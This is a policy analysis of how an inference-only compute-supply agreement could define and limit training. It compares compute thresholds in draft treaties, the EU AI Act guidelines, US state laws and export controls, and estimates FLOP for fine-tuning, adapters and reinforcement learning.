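# Which kinds of training an inference-only compute arrangement should prohibit

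## What an inference-only arrangement is and why "training" needs a definition

An inference-only arrangement is a deal to supply computing power on the condition that the recipient uses it to run AI models, not to train them. Inference means giving a model an input and getting an output, while training changes the model itself. The supplier and the recipient may each be a state or a company. For now, such arrangements are mostly proposals, and some of the large country-level deals supply computing power that could also be used for training. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* describes Stargate UAE, a project of the American developer OpenAI in the Emirates, as enough chips for basically any purpose, and notes that the local firm G42 wants to train its own models.

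Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 H100-class chips to a country whose national language has a few million speakers. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and policy writers use it as a unit of computing capacity. The contract allows inference on existing models and forbids training. The recipient installs a freely downloadable model that writes good English but gets the national language's case endings wrong. An engineer at the education ministry proposes to train it for a few more days on newspapers, statutes and schoolbooks. Would that breach the contract?

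On a literal reading it would, because the model changes. But the supplier probably wasn't thinking of case endings when it wrote the condition.

The same chips can do much more than that. The fleet is small by the field's standards, since the AI Factories that the European Union plans will have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each (Sieker, 2025). But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives prices and chip speeds from which one can calculate that 1,000 H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025 and could perform as much arithmetic in about five weeks as went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The assumed speed is optimistic, and a few months would be more realistic. Either way, the ministry's language project and an attempt to match DeepSeek-V3 could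 run on the same machines under the same contract.

### Why anyone would offer such a deal

Most proposals treat access to AI as one side of a bargain. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs everywhere. States with no say in the design need a reason to join, and they suggest offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Only members could own or operate large stocks of AI chips, which would make membership more valuable. The draft is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble promises the peaceful applications of nuclear technology to all parties. O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* draws on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address, in which the United States offered to promote the peaceful uses of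 a technology in which it led while trying to contain the dangerous ones.

Smaller bargains also exchange access for commitments. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States give allies monitored access to its most advanced private models if they act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. The American chip export rule of January 2025 is a real precedent, though the Trump administration repealed it within months. It let a foreign company get far more chips than its country's cap allowed if the company made verifiable security commitments and gave assurances about human rights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule also restricted the training of certain proprietary models abroad, so it already treated having chips and training on them as separate matters.

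The supplier's own reason for the condition is to limit proliferation. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) points out that sharing resources for AI development, such as computing power, lets more countries build their own systems and so raises fears of proliferation. Sharing access to finished systems carries less of that risk, though it still needs safeguards against misuse. An inference-only arrangement is meant to combine elements of both. The recipient gets machines on its own soil, and the supplier hopes that it has not handed over the means of making a more dangerous model.

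That hope assumes that the models already available are safe enough to run, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or could do much of the work of AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough and the agreement would have to control inference as well.

A supplier that offers a hosted model service keeps the chips and the model and provides only the answers, so it decides whether any training happens. If the supplier instead provides raw chips, the recipient chooses the software, and the supplier relies on the wording of the contract and whatever monitoring the recipient accepts to prevent training.

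The definition of training therefore matters most for raw chips. They are general-purpose hardware, and AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* stresses that the seller has no control over how customers use them after the sale. With chips that could only run models, the arrangement would depend somewhat less on the contract. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list such inference-only chips among the tools whose development must start early, which implies that no one should rely on them yet.

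### Forward pass, backward pass, gradient, FLOP

In a report on American energy infrastructure, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines training as developing AI models and inference as using them. These definitions are good enough for planning power stations, but they do not help the education ministry, which would develop a model and use it within the same week. The distinction therefore has to be based on the arithmetic involved.

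A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in large tables called matrices. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. In a forward pass, the chip multiplies these numbers by the first matrix, applies some simple functions and passes the result to the next layer, repeating this until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, without changing the weights.

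During training, the software compares the prediction from a forward pass with the right answer and expresses the mismatch as one number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. Finally, the software adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

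A model with a single weight shows the whole cycle. Its output is the weight times the input, so with a weight of 0.5 and an input of 2, the forward pass gives 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the loss 1.44. Frontier training repeats this cycle many times, updating a very large number of weights at once and using a more elaborate rule for the size of the step.

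Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, and FLOP per second is a speed. A forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice that. A model with eight billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion FLOP to process a token in inference and 48 billion to learn from one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats this three-to-one ratio as something a cheater cannot avoid, because a recipient can train less or move the energy use around but cannot train without the step that updates the weights.

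Defining training as "running backward passes" would leave out methods that change a model's weights without computing gradients. Gradients are the most efficient known way to improve a large model, but an evolution strategy, though usually inefficient, can do it using only forward passes. It makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, tests them all, and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored best.

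### Five activities to sort

The supplier writes the condition with frontier pretraining in mind. The weights start as random numbers, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and the loop of forward pass, backward pass and update runs for weeks or months until general abilities appear. Anthropic expects a single frontier training run in 2028 to need a five-gigawatt data centre. A thousand H100s, with their servers, draw somewhat more than one megawatt, so the recipient in the example is thousands of times too small to compete at that level, whatever its contract permits.

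Full fine-tuning starts from a finished model and runs the same training loop as pretraining on new material, and it can change every weight. It is the simplest way to teach a model a language. It differs from pretraining only in its starting point and, usually, the amount of text. A recipient could train for months on an ever larger dataset and still call the run fine-tuning, so a rule that permits fine-tuning without saying how much permits a lot of training.

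A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Take one matrix W in the model, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The engineer adds two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the model now computes with

W + BA

where it used W before. Only A and B change during training. W contains 16,777,216 numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent as many. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original and then drifts away from it as training goes on. The saving in computation is much smaller than the saving in trained numbers, because each example still has to pass forwards and backwards through the big frozen matrices.

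Two properties of adapters complicate drafting a rule. First, the engineer chooses the width, here 8. At a width of 2,048, A and B contain exactly as many numbers as W, so calling something an adapter doesn't limit its size. Second, after training, the engineer can permanently add BA into W. The result is a single ordinary matrix, in a file of the same form as a fully fine-tuned model's. If a clause allowed training as long as "the original weights stay unchanged", the ministry's compliance would depend on whether it kept its adapter in a separate file.

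Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. For example, a small model with a few billion weights might be given mathematics problems with known answers but no worked solutions. The model writes four attempts at one problem, each called a rollout. A checking program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.5, so the successful attempts score 0.5 above it and the failed ones 0.5 below. The backward pass then adjusts the weights in proportion to those differences, making the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Repeating this over thousands of problems can make the model better at the task.

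Generating rollouts blurs the line between running a model and training it, because the work is entirely inference but its output is used for training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes inference that improves answers for outside users from inference that serves a training programme inside a laboratory, and argues that the consequences for governance depend heavily on which of the two grows. The chip performs the same operations in both cases. A recipient could generate rollouts on the supplied chips, update the weights on its own machines, load the new weights back, and truthfully report that the supplied chips had never run a backward pass.

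Continual learning goes on while a model is in use. One system might collect its users' corrections during the day and adjust its weights overnight, which is training in the ordinary sense, done in small instalments. Another might leave its weights unchanged but write notes to a file and read the relevant ones back in as part of later inputs, so that a correction made in March still shapes an answer in June. This second system only performs forward passes, yet it may get better at its job every week. The nearest familiar practice is prompting, which Scher and colleagues leave off their list of the methods used to create frontier models because it does not change the parameters.

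### Two ways to get the definition wrong

A definition of training can be so broad that it bans harmless adaptation. "Any change to any weight" would prohibit the ministry's adapter as well as the attempt to match DeepSeek-V3. The recipient would then have $31 million worth of chips but a model that cannot spell, which would make the arrangement somewhat less attractive. Clare and colleagues say that technological self-determination is one of the main motives for calls for benefit sharing, and they warn that some arrangements leave recipients dependent on the states that supply them. A ban on all adaptation would increase that dependence.

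A definition can also permit dangerous improvement. A rule against pretraining alone allows months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the strongest published model. A rule against backward passes on the supplied chips allows those chips to generate rollouts that are used to update a model on other chips. This error is harder to repair than an overly strict rule, because a supplier can relax a strict rule the following year but can't recover model weights once they have been copied.

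Even if the rule follows the supplier's purpose and bans only training that advances AI capabilities, somebody must decide which training that is. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to move computing power out of capabilities research, and they need a separate supplement to define where such research ends. Permitting a limited amount of training also makes inspection harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the rhythm of training in a site's electricity use, but notes that it would also pick up any permitted fine-tuning, without showing how large the run was. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, and only one sets a strict limit on post-training, the training of existing models, which is the category the ministry's plan falls under.

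## How draft agreements and existing laws define and count training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the only proposal with a strict limit on post-training. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, using gradients or any other search or learning method. Its examples include pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself) and large searches for good training settings that update the parameters.

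### What "optimises" covers

This wording settles much of the education ministry's case. Training an adapter is a training run, because the added matrices are also weights and the draft lists fine-tuning without setting a minimum number of changed weights. This is true whether the ministry merges the adapter into the model or keeps it in a separate file. Training with an evolution strategy also counts, even though it uses no backward pass.

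Some operations change a model's weights without optimising them, and these seem to fall outside the draft's definition of training. Engineers often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper chips. This may change every weight, but it isn't a search for a better model, so a ban on all weight changes would prohibit it for no good reason. Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models is a harder case, because it takes almost no arithmetic but can give the result some of the abilities of both. Under the draft's wording, the averaging probably doesn't count as training, though the two fine-tuning runs do.

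The definition covers a system that adjusts its weights every night, but not one that only writes itself notes. The draft has no rule on whether a year of nightly adjustments counts as one run or 365, which matters a good deal because the limits apply to each run.

The definition also doesn't fully cover computation that prepares for training. It lists reinforcement learning, and generating rollouts is part of the process that optimises the weights, so rollouts presumably count towards the total. It is less clear whether the total includes the compute another model used to write training text a month earlier. Scher and colleagues mention data generation, but in a separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Their articles on training have no rule for adding the compute used to generate data to the run that later learns from it. A recipient could use most of its computing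 time to write and filter practice problems, then report only the short training run at the end.

### Limits at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations

The definition is broad, but the draft's limits depend on the size of the training run. Anyone may do a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the treaty body. The draft requires advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and forbids larger ones. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The ministry could train its eight-billion-weight model on about 200 billion tokens before reaching the lowest limit, far more than a small country's newspapers, statutes and schoolbooks would supply.

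Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They count training operations instead, which are relatively easy to define and measure. They also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves the parties less room to argue about what they meant than a description does.

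They set the top limit slightly below the computation used to train models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models trained within the limit using mid-2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and they wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved.

The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many with openly released weights. A treaty can't stop people from running models they have already downloaded, but Scher and colleagues think it can stop them from making large modifications. A supplier who hands over chips is in a similar position, because so many models are freely available.

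The lowest limit is meant to leave hobbyists unaffected. Reaching 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. The treaty body can also test models trained in the band above this limit to learn whether algorithms are improving despite the treaty, and lower the limits if they are.

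Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10^24 at the start. The draft therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as training. A supplier that copied only the three numbers into a contract would leave out the research restrictions, so it would need to revise the numbers regularly or accept that the same limits allowed more capable models each year.

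The rules also need to specify how to count operations on numbers of different lengths. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, a developer could halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit. The draft prevents this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

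The treaty counts any training of a model that predates it as post-training, which stops a developer from taking a half-finished old model and claiming the higher limit for pretraining. According to the explanatory notes, the ban on post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP is meant for old models, but the treaty's text applies it to new ones too. Suppose a developer pretrains a new model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. Under the text, the second run is illegal. If the developer could pass the whole project off as pretraining, its 4 × 10^23 FLOP would need only approval.

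The other problem is that the limits apply to individual runs, and the articles that define and restrict training don't specify whether successive runs on one model count toward the same limit. Inspectors have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse the fifth in a series, but they would not hear about smaller runs. A hundred consecutive runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP come to almost 10^24, ten times the limit for post-training. A contract could avoid this fairly easily by counting all the training a model has received since the chips arrived.

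### Approval, approved techniques and exceptions

A developer that wants to train in the monitored band must report its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can withhold approval. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

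The inspectors also compare the code with a whitelist of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues want the list partly to check compliance with the research ban, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. In an inference-only arrangement, the supplier could use a similar list to allow adapters on certain named models but not reinforcement learning, so that the rules covered the kind of training as well as the amount.

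Inspection of this sort requires a lot of disclosure. The ministry could show its schoolbooks to anyone, but a hospital adapting a model to its patients' records could not share those records so freely. The draft therefore provides for supervised access, logging and review on site, and it forbids inspectors to carry data away. If inspectors don't get enough access, the technical body may refuse to allow the training run.

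The draft agreement makes exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the head of the technical body considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 under oversight, or make approval the default for a run in the monitored band. The draft doesn't mention teaching a model a national language, but this could qualify as one of the other activities considered safe. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, could each veto that exception. In a deal between one supplier and one recipient, only the supplier would probably have a veto, so the recipient has good reason to want its exceptions written down before the chips arrive.

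The draft treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever its actual purpose. A recipient that exceeded the 10^23 limit therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that it had only been training the model on grammar.

### The limits in other proposals

Other drafters have chosen very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the limits in four full proposals from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four works in its survey focus on verification and don't specify limits.

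| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Separate rule for post-training | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitored) | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | Licence for modifications that increase capabilities | Licensed above 10^17 FLOP per second, banned above 10^19 |
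| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensed) | None | Licensed above 10^18 FLOP per second, banned above 10^20 |

The highest thresholds for a ban are a thousand times the lowest. A ban at 10^27 FLOP is meant for frontier companies and would forbid almost nothing as a condition on a small recipient. Even at the optimistic speed assumed earlier, the fleet of 1,000 H100s would need about thirty years to reach that total.

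The limits on speed would affect that fleet much sooner. It performs just under 10^18 operations per second, which is almost exactly Aguirre's licensing threshold and about ten times the threshold of Miotti and colleagues. Because these rules apply to capacity, they can bring a site under supervision before anyone has determined whether a particular job is training or inference. But they don't distinguish between the two, so an inference-only arrangement would still need a way to do so.

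Miotti and colleagues are the only others with a separate rule for post-training. Their rule applies when a modification increases the model's capabilities, and it has no FLOP figure. In principle this is closer to a supplier's concern, and it could catch a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect. But somebody has to measure the effect, perhaps before the training has happened. A model that learns the case endings of a new language has gained a capability in the ordinary sense, so the ministry might need a licence for an adapter that Scher and colleagues would let it train without notice.

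If a proposal sets one limit for all training, its drafters need to decide whether a model's earlier training counts toward the limit when someone else trains it further. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a published model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a recipient adds 2 × 10^24. The recipient has exceeded the limit if all the training counts, but has used only a fifth of it if the earlier training is excluded.

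### Inference first in "AI 2040"

The proposals above would let people run models and do some training from the start. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters and policy researchers at the AI Futures Project, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than race to build it. Under the deal, companies in several countries keep training models, but they scale up slowly and share their research with one another.

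*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a plan that seems to widen the permitted workloads in stages. The first stage would verify that monitored chips are used only for inference from permitted models. The second would verify that training respects agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The second stage is arguably harder technically, but it lets some training continue.

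The phrase "permitted models" changes the ministry's position, because the ministry would have to submit its adapted model for approval. One way to verify inference is to rerun a sample of the recipient's inputs on an approved copy of the model and see whether the outputs match. A model with a home-made adapter would give different outputs and fail, even if the ministry had trained the adapter entirely on its own computers. A rule of this kind controls which weights may run on the supplied chips, so a supplier could enforce it without defining training. The supplier would still need a standard for deciding which adapted models to approve.

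In the plan's later stage, data centres that train frontier models would disclose their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers could keep their work private. Governments would review one another's research and negotiate over anything they objected to. The plan would also forbid letting automated AI research set off a rapid jump in capabilities. Governments would thus settle much of what training is allowed through negotiation, which may suit two great powers but gives a small recipient little certainty when it signs.

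Dean and Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2040*, have since proposed an accounting method that could make such a line easier to apply within AI companies. A company logs each job in GPU-hours (hours of chip time) and classifies it as research and development, inference for customers, internal inference or monitoring. Rollouts count as internal inference. The company then separates work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. The capabilities share includes data generation, data filtering and any internal inference that supports them.

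The log also records whether inference for customers feeds into training. In an example disclosure, serving customers takes 19 per cent of the company's computing power and capabilities research takes 64 per cent, with a separate 2 per cent for customer traffic that later becomes training material. This separate category covers the case of a recipient who generates data on one machine and trains on another. But an answer written in March may become training data in June, and the company would then have to correct its log.

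Rollouts also tend to look larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP, because a chip generating text one token at a time often spends much of its time moving weights out of memory, leaving its arithmetic units partly idle. GPU-hours may be the better measure for a supplier worried about how much of its hardware contributes to training. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat.

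### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to document the models and summarise their training data, among other things, but it doesn't ban any amount of training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

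Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, and so responsible for it, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission assumed that a modification this large would significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It acknowledged that few modifications were large enough at the time.

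Many developers don't publish how much computation they used, so the Commission added fallback values. If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

The European criterion rises with the compute used to train the original model, while the limit from Scher and colleagues is fixed. For DeepSeek-V3, one third of the original compute is 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow for post-training. The two rules agree for an original trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Below that level the European criterion is stricter, and above it the fixed limit is. The fraction gives the largest models the largest allowances, which is a problem for a supplier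 who fears that a recipient will improve the strongest published models.

The European method of counting is more useful. The total covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, generating synthetic data (material produced by a model) and fine-tuning. The computation used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer discards the data, so someone who generates ten solutions to each problem and keeps the best one must count all ten. If a developer merges the weights of several models, the computation that produced those weights also counts. These rules fill two of the gaps in the treaty draft.

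The Commission doesn't count evaluations, since testing a model doesn't improve it. It also leaves out the training of reward models, which are separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Leaving out the parent's training makes sense if the aim is to avoid counting the same computation toward every model derived from a large one. It is a weakness if the aim is to limit proliferation, because a small model may get much of its ability from a parent whose training doesn't appear in its total.

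Developers can estimate the total in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of that speed they actually reached. If the 1,000 H100s ran for ten days at 40 per cent of peak, the result would be

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 864,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, because the forward and backward passes together take six FLOP per weight for each token. An inspector could compare the two estimates and ask about any large difference.

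The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent, so the true figure in the example could lie between about 2.4 and 4.4 × 10^23. That margin is reasonable for a law that assigns paperwork, but it would cause disputes under a ban at 10^23, because a recipient that honestly reported 0.9 × 10^23 might have used 1.17 × 10^23. A supplier that wanted to use the same margin could set its reporting limit well below its ban, so that nobody reached the disputed range without discussing it first.

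The words "prior to deployment" fit a model that a company finishes and then releases better than a system that keeps learning in use. If the ministry put its model into service in January and updated the weights every night until December, it is unclear how much of the year's training would count toward the total. An inference-only contract that borrowed the European method should drop those words, or it might exempt the training most likely to take place on chips supplied for running models.

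### American state laws and export controls

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. Both integer and floating-point operations count, so a developer can't avoid the law by switching to integer arithmetic.

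Adding all of this compute together prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting one large project into many small runs. It could also have made anyone who slightly adjusted a very large published model a frontier developer. The legislature avoided this by requiring that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition. If the ministry trained an adapter for a model above 10^26 operations, it would be working with a frontier model but would not become a frontier developer. Frontier developers have transparency and incident-reporting duties, which are heavier for those earning more than $500 million a year, but none needs permission to start a training run.

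The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a computing cost above $100 million. But it could cover smaller models too, because it classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The European count disregards whether a model was distilled from another. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments to bring it close to California's law.

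Federal export policy has used both the amount and the kind of computation to define what it controls. The chip rule of January 2025, since repealed, controlled exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In a policy statement that May, the Commerce Department warned that a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows two things: that the provider will train AI models for customers based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement sets no minimum number of operations for that training.

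This is perhaps the nearest American precedent for an inference-only condition, since it separates training from other uses of the same rented chips. But it depends on what the exporter knows about the customer and the purpose. A supplier worried about models spreading beyond a friendly recipient could not rely on either test, because the first user may be harmless.

### A ban needs a different number from a duty

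Suppose a recipient fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid this because it is five times their limit for post-training. Miotti and colleagues might require a licence if the model became more capable. Under the European guidelines, the recipient would not become a provider, because the fine-tuning used only a sixth of the original training compute. California counts the original training and the fine-tuning together, and the total of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is about a thirtieth of its threshold for a frontier model.

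These results differ largely because the numbers serve different purposes. The European fraction divides responsibility between two companies, and California's 10^26 threshold identifies a handful of developers for public scrutiny. If a legislature sets such a threshold too high, it misses some reports for a year or two and can then lower it, but a supplier can't undo training that has already happened.

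The draft treaty and existing laws also differ in when they apply. Most European duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, which may never happen if the model stays on the recipient's own servers. An inference-only condition has to apply before the training run begins, so the draft treaty's advance approval is a better template than any of the existing laws. However, the European rules for counting the compute used for synthetic data and merged models would make the treaty's limits harder to evade.

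## How much computation each kind of training uses

The education ministry can estimate where its project would fall among these limits before it switches on any chips. It needs to know P, the number of weights in the model, and D, the number of tokens the model processes during training. D includes repeats, so a schoolbook that the model processes four times counts four times.

### Counting operations per token

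The forward pass costs 2P FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass costs twice that because it does two jobs of the same size. At each layer, the software multiplies the incoming error signal by the layer's weights to get the signal for the layer before it, and this costs 2P over the whole model. It also multiplies the error signal by the layer's inputs to get a gradient for every weight, which costs another 2P. Pretraining and full fine-tuning therefore both take

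C ≈ 6PD.

The formula leaves out the step that then updates the weights, because that step needs only a few operations per weight and runs once per batch of text.

Adapter training skips the gradients for the fixed weights. The error signal still has to pass through them, as the machine-learning writer Raschka explains, because adapters in the earlier layers can't learn without it. That leaves 2P for the forward pass and 2P for the error signal:

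C ≈ 4PD.

A narrow adapter's arithmetic adds less than 1 per cent to the computation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing research of the same title by Thinking Machines Lab, gives the total as about 67 per cent of the computation for full fine-tuning, which matches the two-thirds figure above. An adapter saves much more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning with a common optimiser takes around 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for eight billion weights, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. With an adapter, the fixed model takes 16 gigabytes, so the job can fit on one chip.

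Reinforcement learning adds the cost of writing the attempts:

C ≈ 2P × (tokens generated) + 6P × (tokens trained on).

If the model is trained once on every token it generates, this comes to 8P per token. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses 8P for its own method and 10P for GRPO, a standard RL method, because its version of GRPO runs one more forward pass to recompute each token's probability under the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses 10P, but its extra pass goes through a fixed reference copy of the model. The number of tokens usually matters more than the computation per token. On the same seven-billion-weight model, GRPO took about nine times as much computation per round as the method in *A Model Can Help Itself*, and the extra pass accounts for a factor of only 1.25.

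Discarded attempts can add a lot to the total. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2P FLOPs for every sampled token, including those in rejected attempts. Suppose a model writes ten solutions of equal length and trains on the one that is right. Generation then uses 20P FLOPs for each token the model trains on, and the update uses 6P, so an inspector who counted only the updates would see less than a quarter of the computation.

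Scoring the attempts can use even more computation. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to write hints for a second model that stays fixed. To score eight sets of hints for one problem, the system generates 1,024 answers and makes 1,024 calls to a judge. A typical training step takes 413 seconds. Answering and judging take about 385 of those seconds and the update takes about 10, so counting only the model that learns would leave out nearly all the work.

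### Active weights and long inputs

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's weights. For these models, P has to be the number of active weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token, according to the survey *LLMs4All* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so

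6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite.

Using all 671 billion weights would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and well above the European threshold for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for dense models, which use every weight for every token. A contract that copied the formula without that restriction would greatly overcount the computation used to train mixture-of-experts models.

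The formula gives too low a count for long inputs, because a language model also compares each token with the ones before it, and that work grows with the length of the text. For a typical eight-billion-weight model, the comparisons add roughly a tenth to the arithmetic at 8,000 tokens, and at 128,000 they can take more arithmetic than the weights do. Engineers also often save memory by repeating parts of the forward pass during training, which can raise the arithmetic per token from 6P to as much as 8P. The Commission lets developers leave this repetition out, so an honest count from the formula may be a quarter lower than the arithmetic the chips performed.

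### The five activities on one model

This example assumes a dense model with eight billion weights, about the size the ministry might choose. Pretraining uses 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning uses one billion tokens of national text and updates either all the weights or only an adapter. The RL run has 1,000 steps, each with 1,024 rollouts of 8,000 tokens. In continual learning, a million citizens each exchange 1,000 tokens a day with the model, and it trains on all of those tokens every night.

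| Activity | FLOP per token | Tokens | Total FLOP | Compared with the draft treaty's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6P | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval, below the ban at 10^24 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6P | 1 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 | About 1/200 of 10^22 |
| Low-rank adapter | 4P | 1 billion | 3.2 × 10^19 | About 1/300 of 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8P | 8.2 billion | 5.2 × 10^20 | About 1/19 of 10^22 |
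| Nightly updates | 6P | 1 billion a day | 4.8 × 10^19 a day | Passes 10^22 after 208 days, if the runs count together |

Pretraining a model takes 15,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning it, so any limit between those two amounts would separate them. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation as training an adapter, so a rule that allowed adapters and banned full fine-tuning would need some reason other than computation.

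The draft treaty would allow the pretraining run with approval, because its 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is below the level at which training is banned. The Commission's worked examples, for models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion weights, range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and would also need only approval. California's threshold for frontier developers is much higher, at about 140 times the total for the eight-billion-weight model. Even so, a contract that copied only the treaty's limits would leave room for pretraining smaller models, so it would not be inference-only in any ordinary sense.

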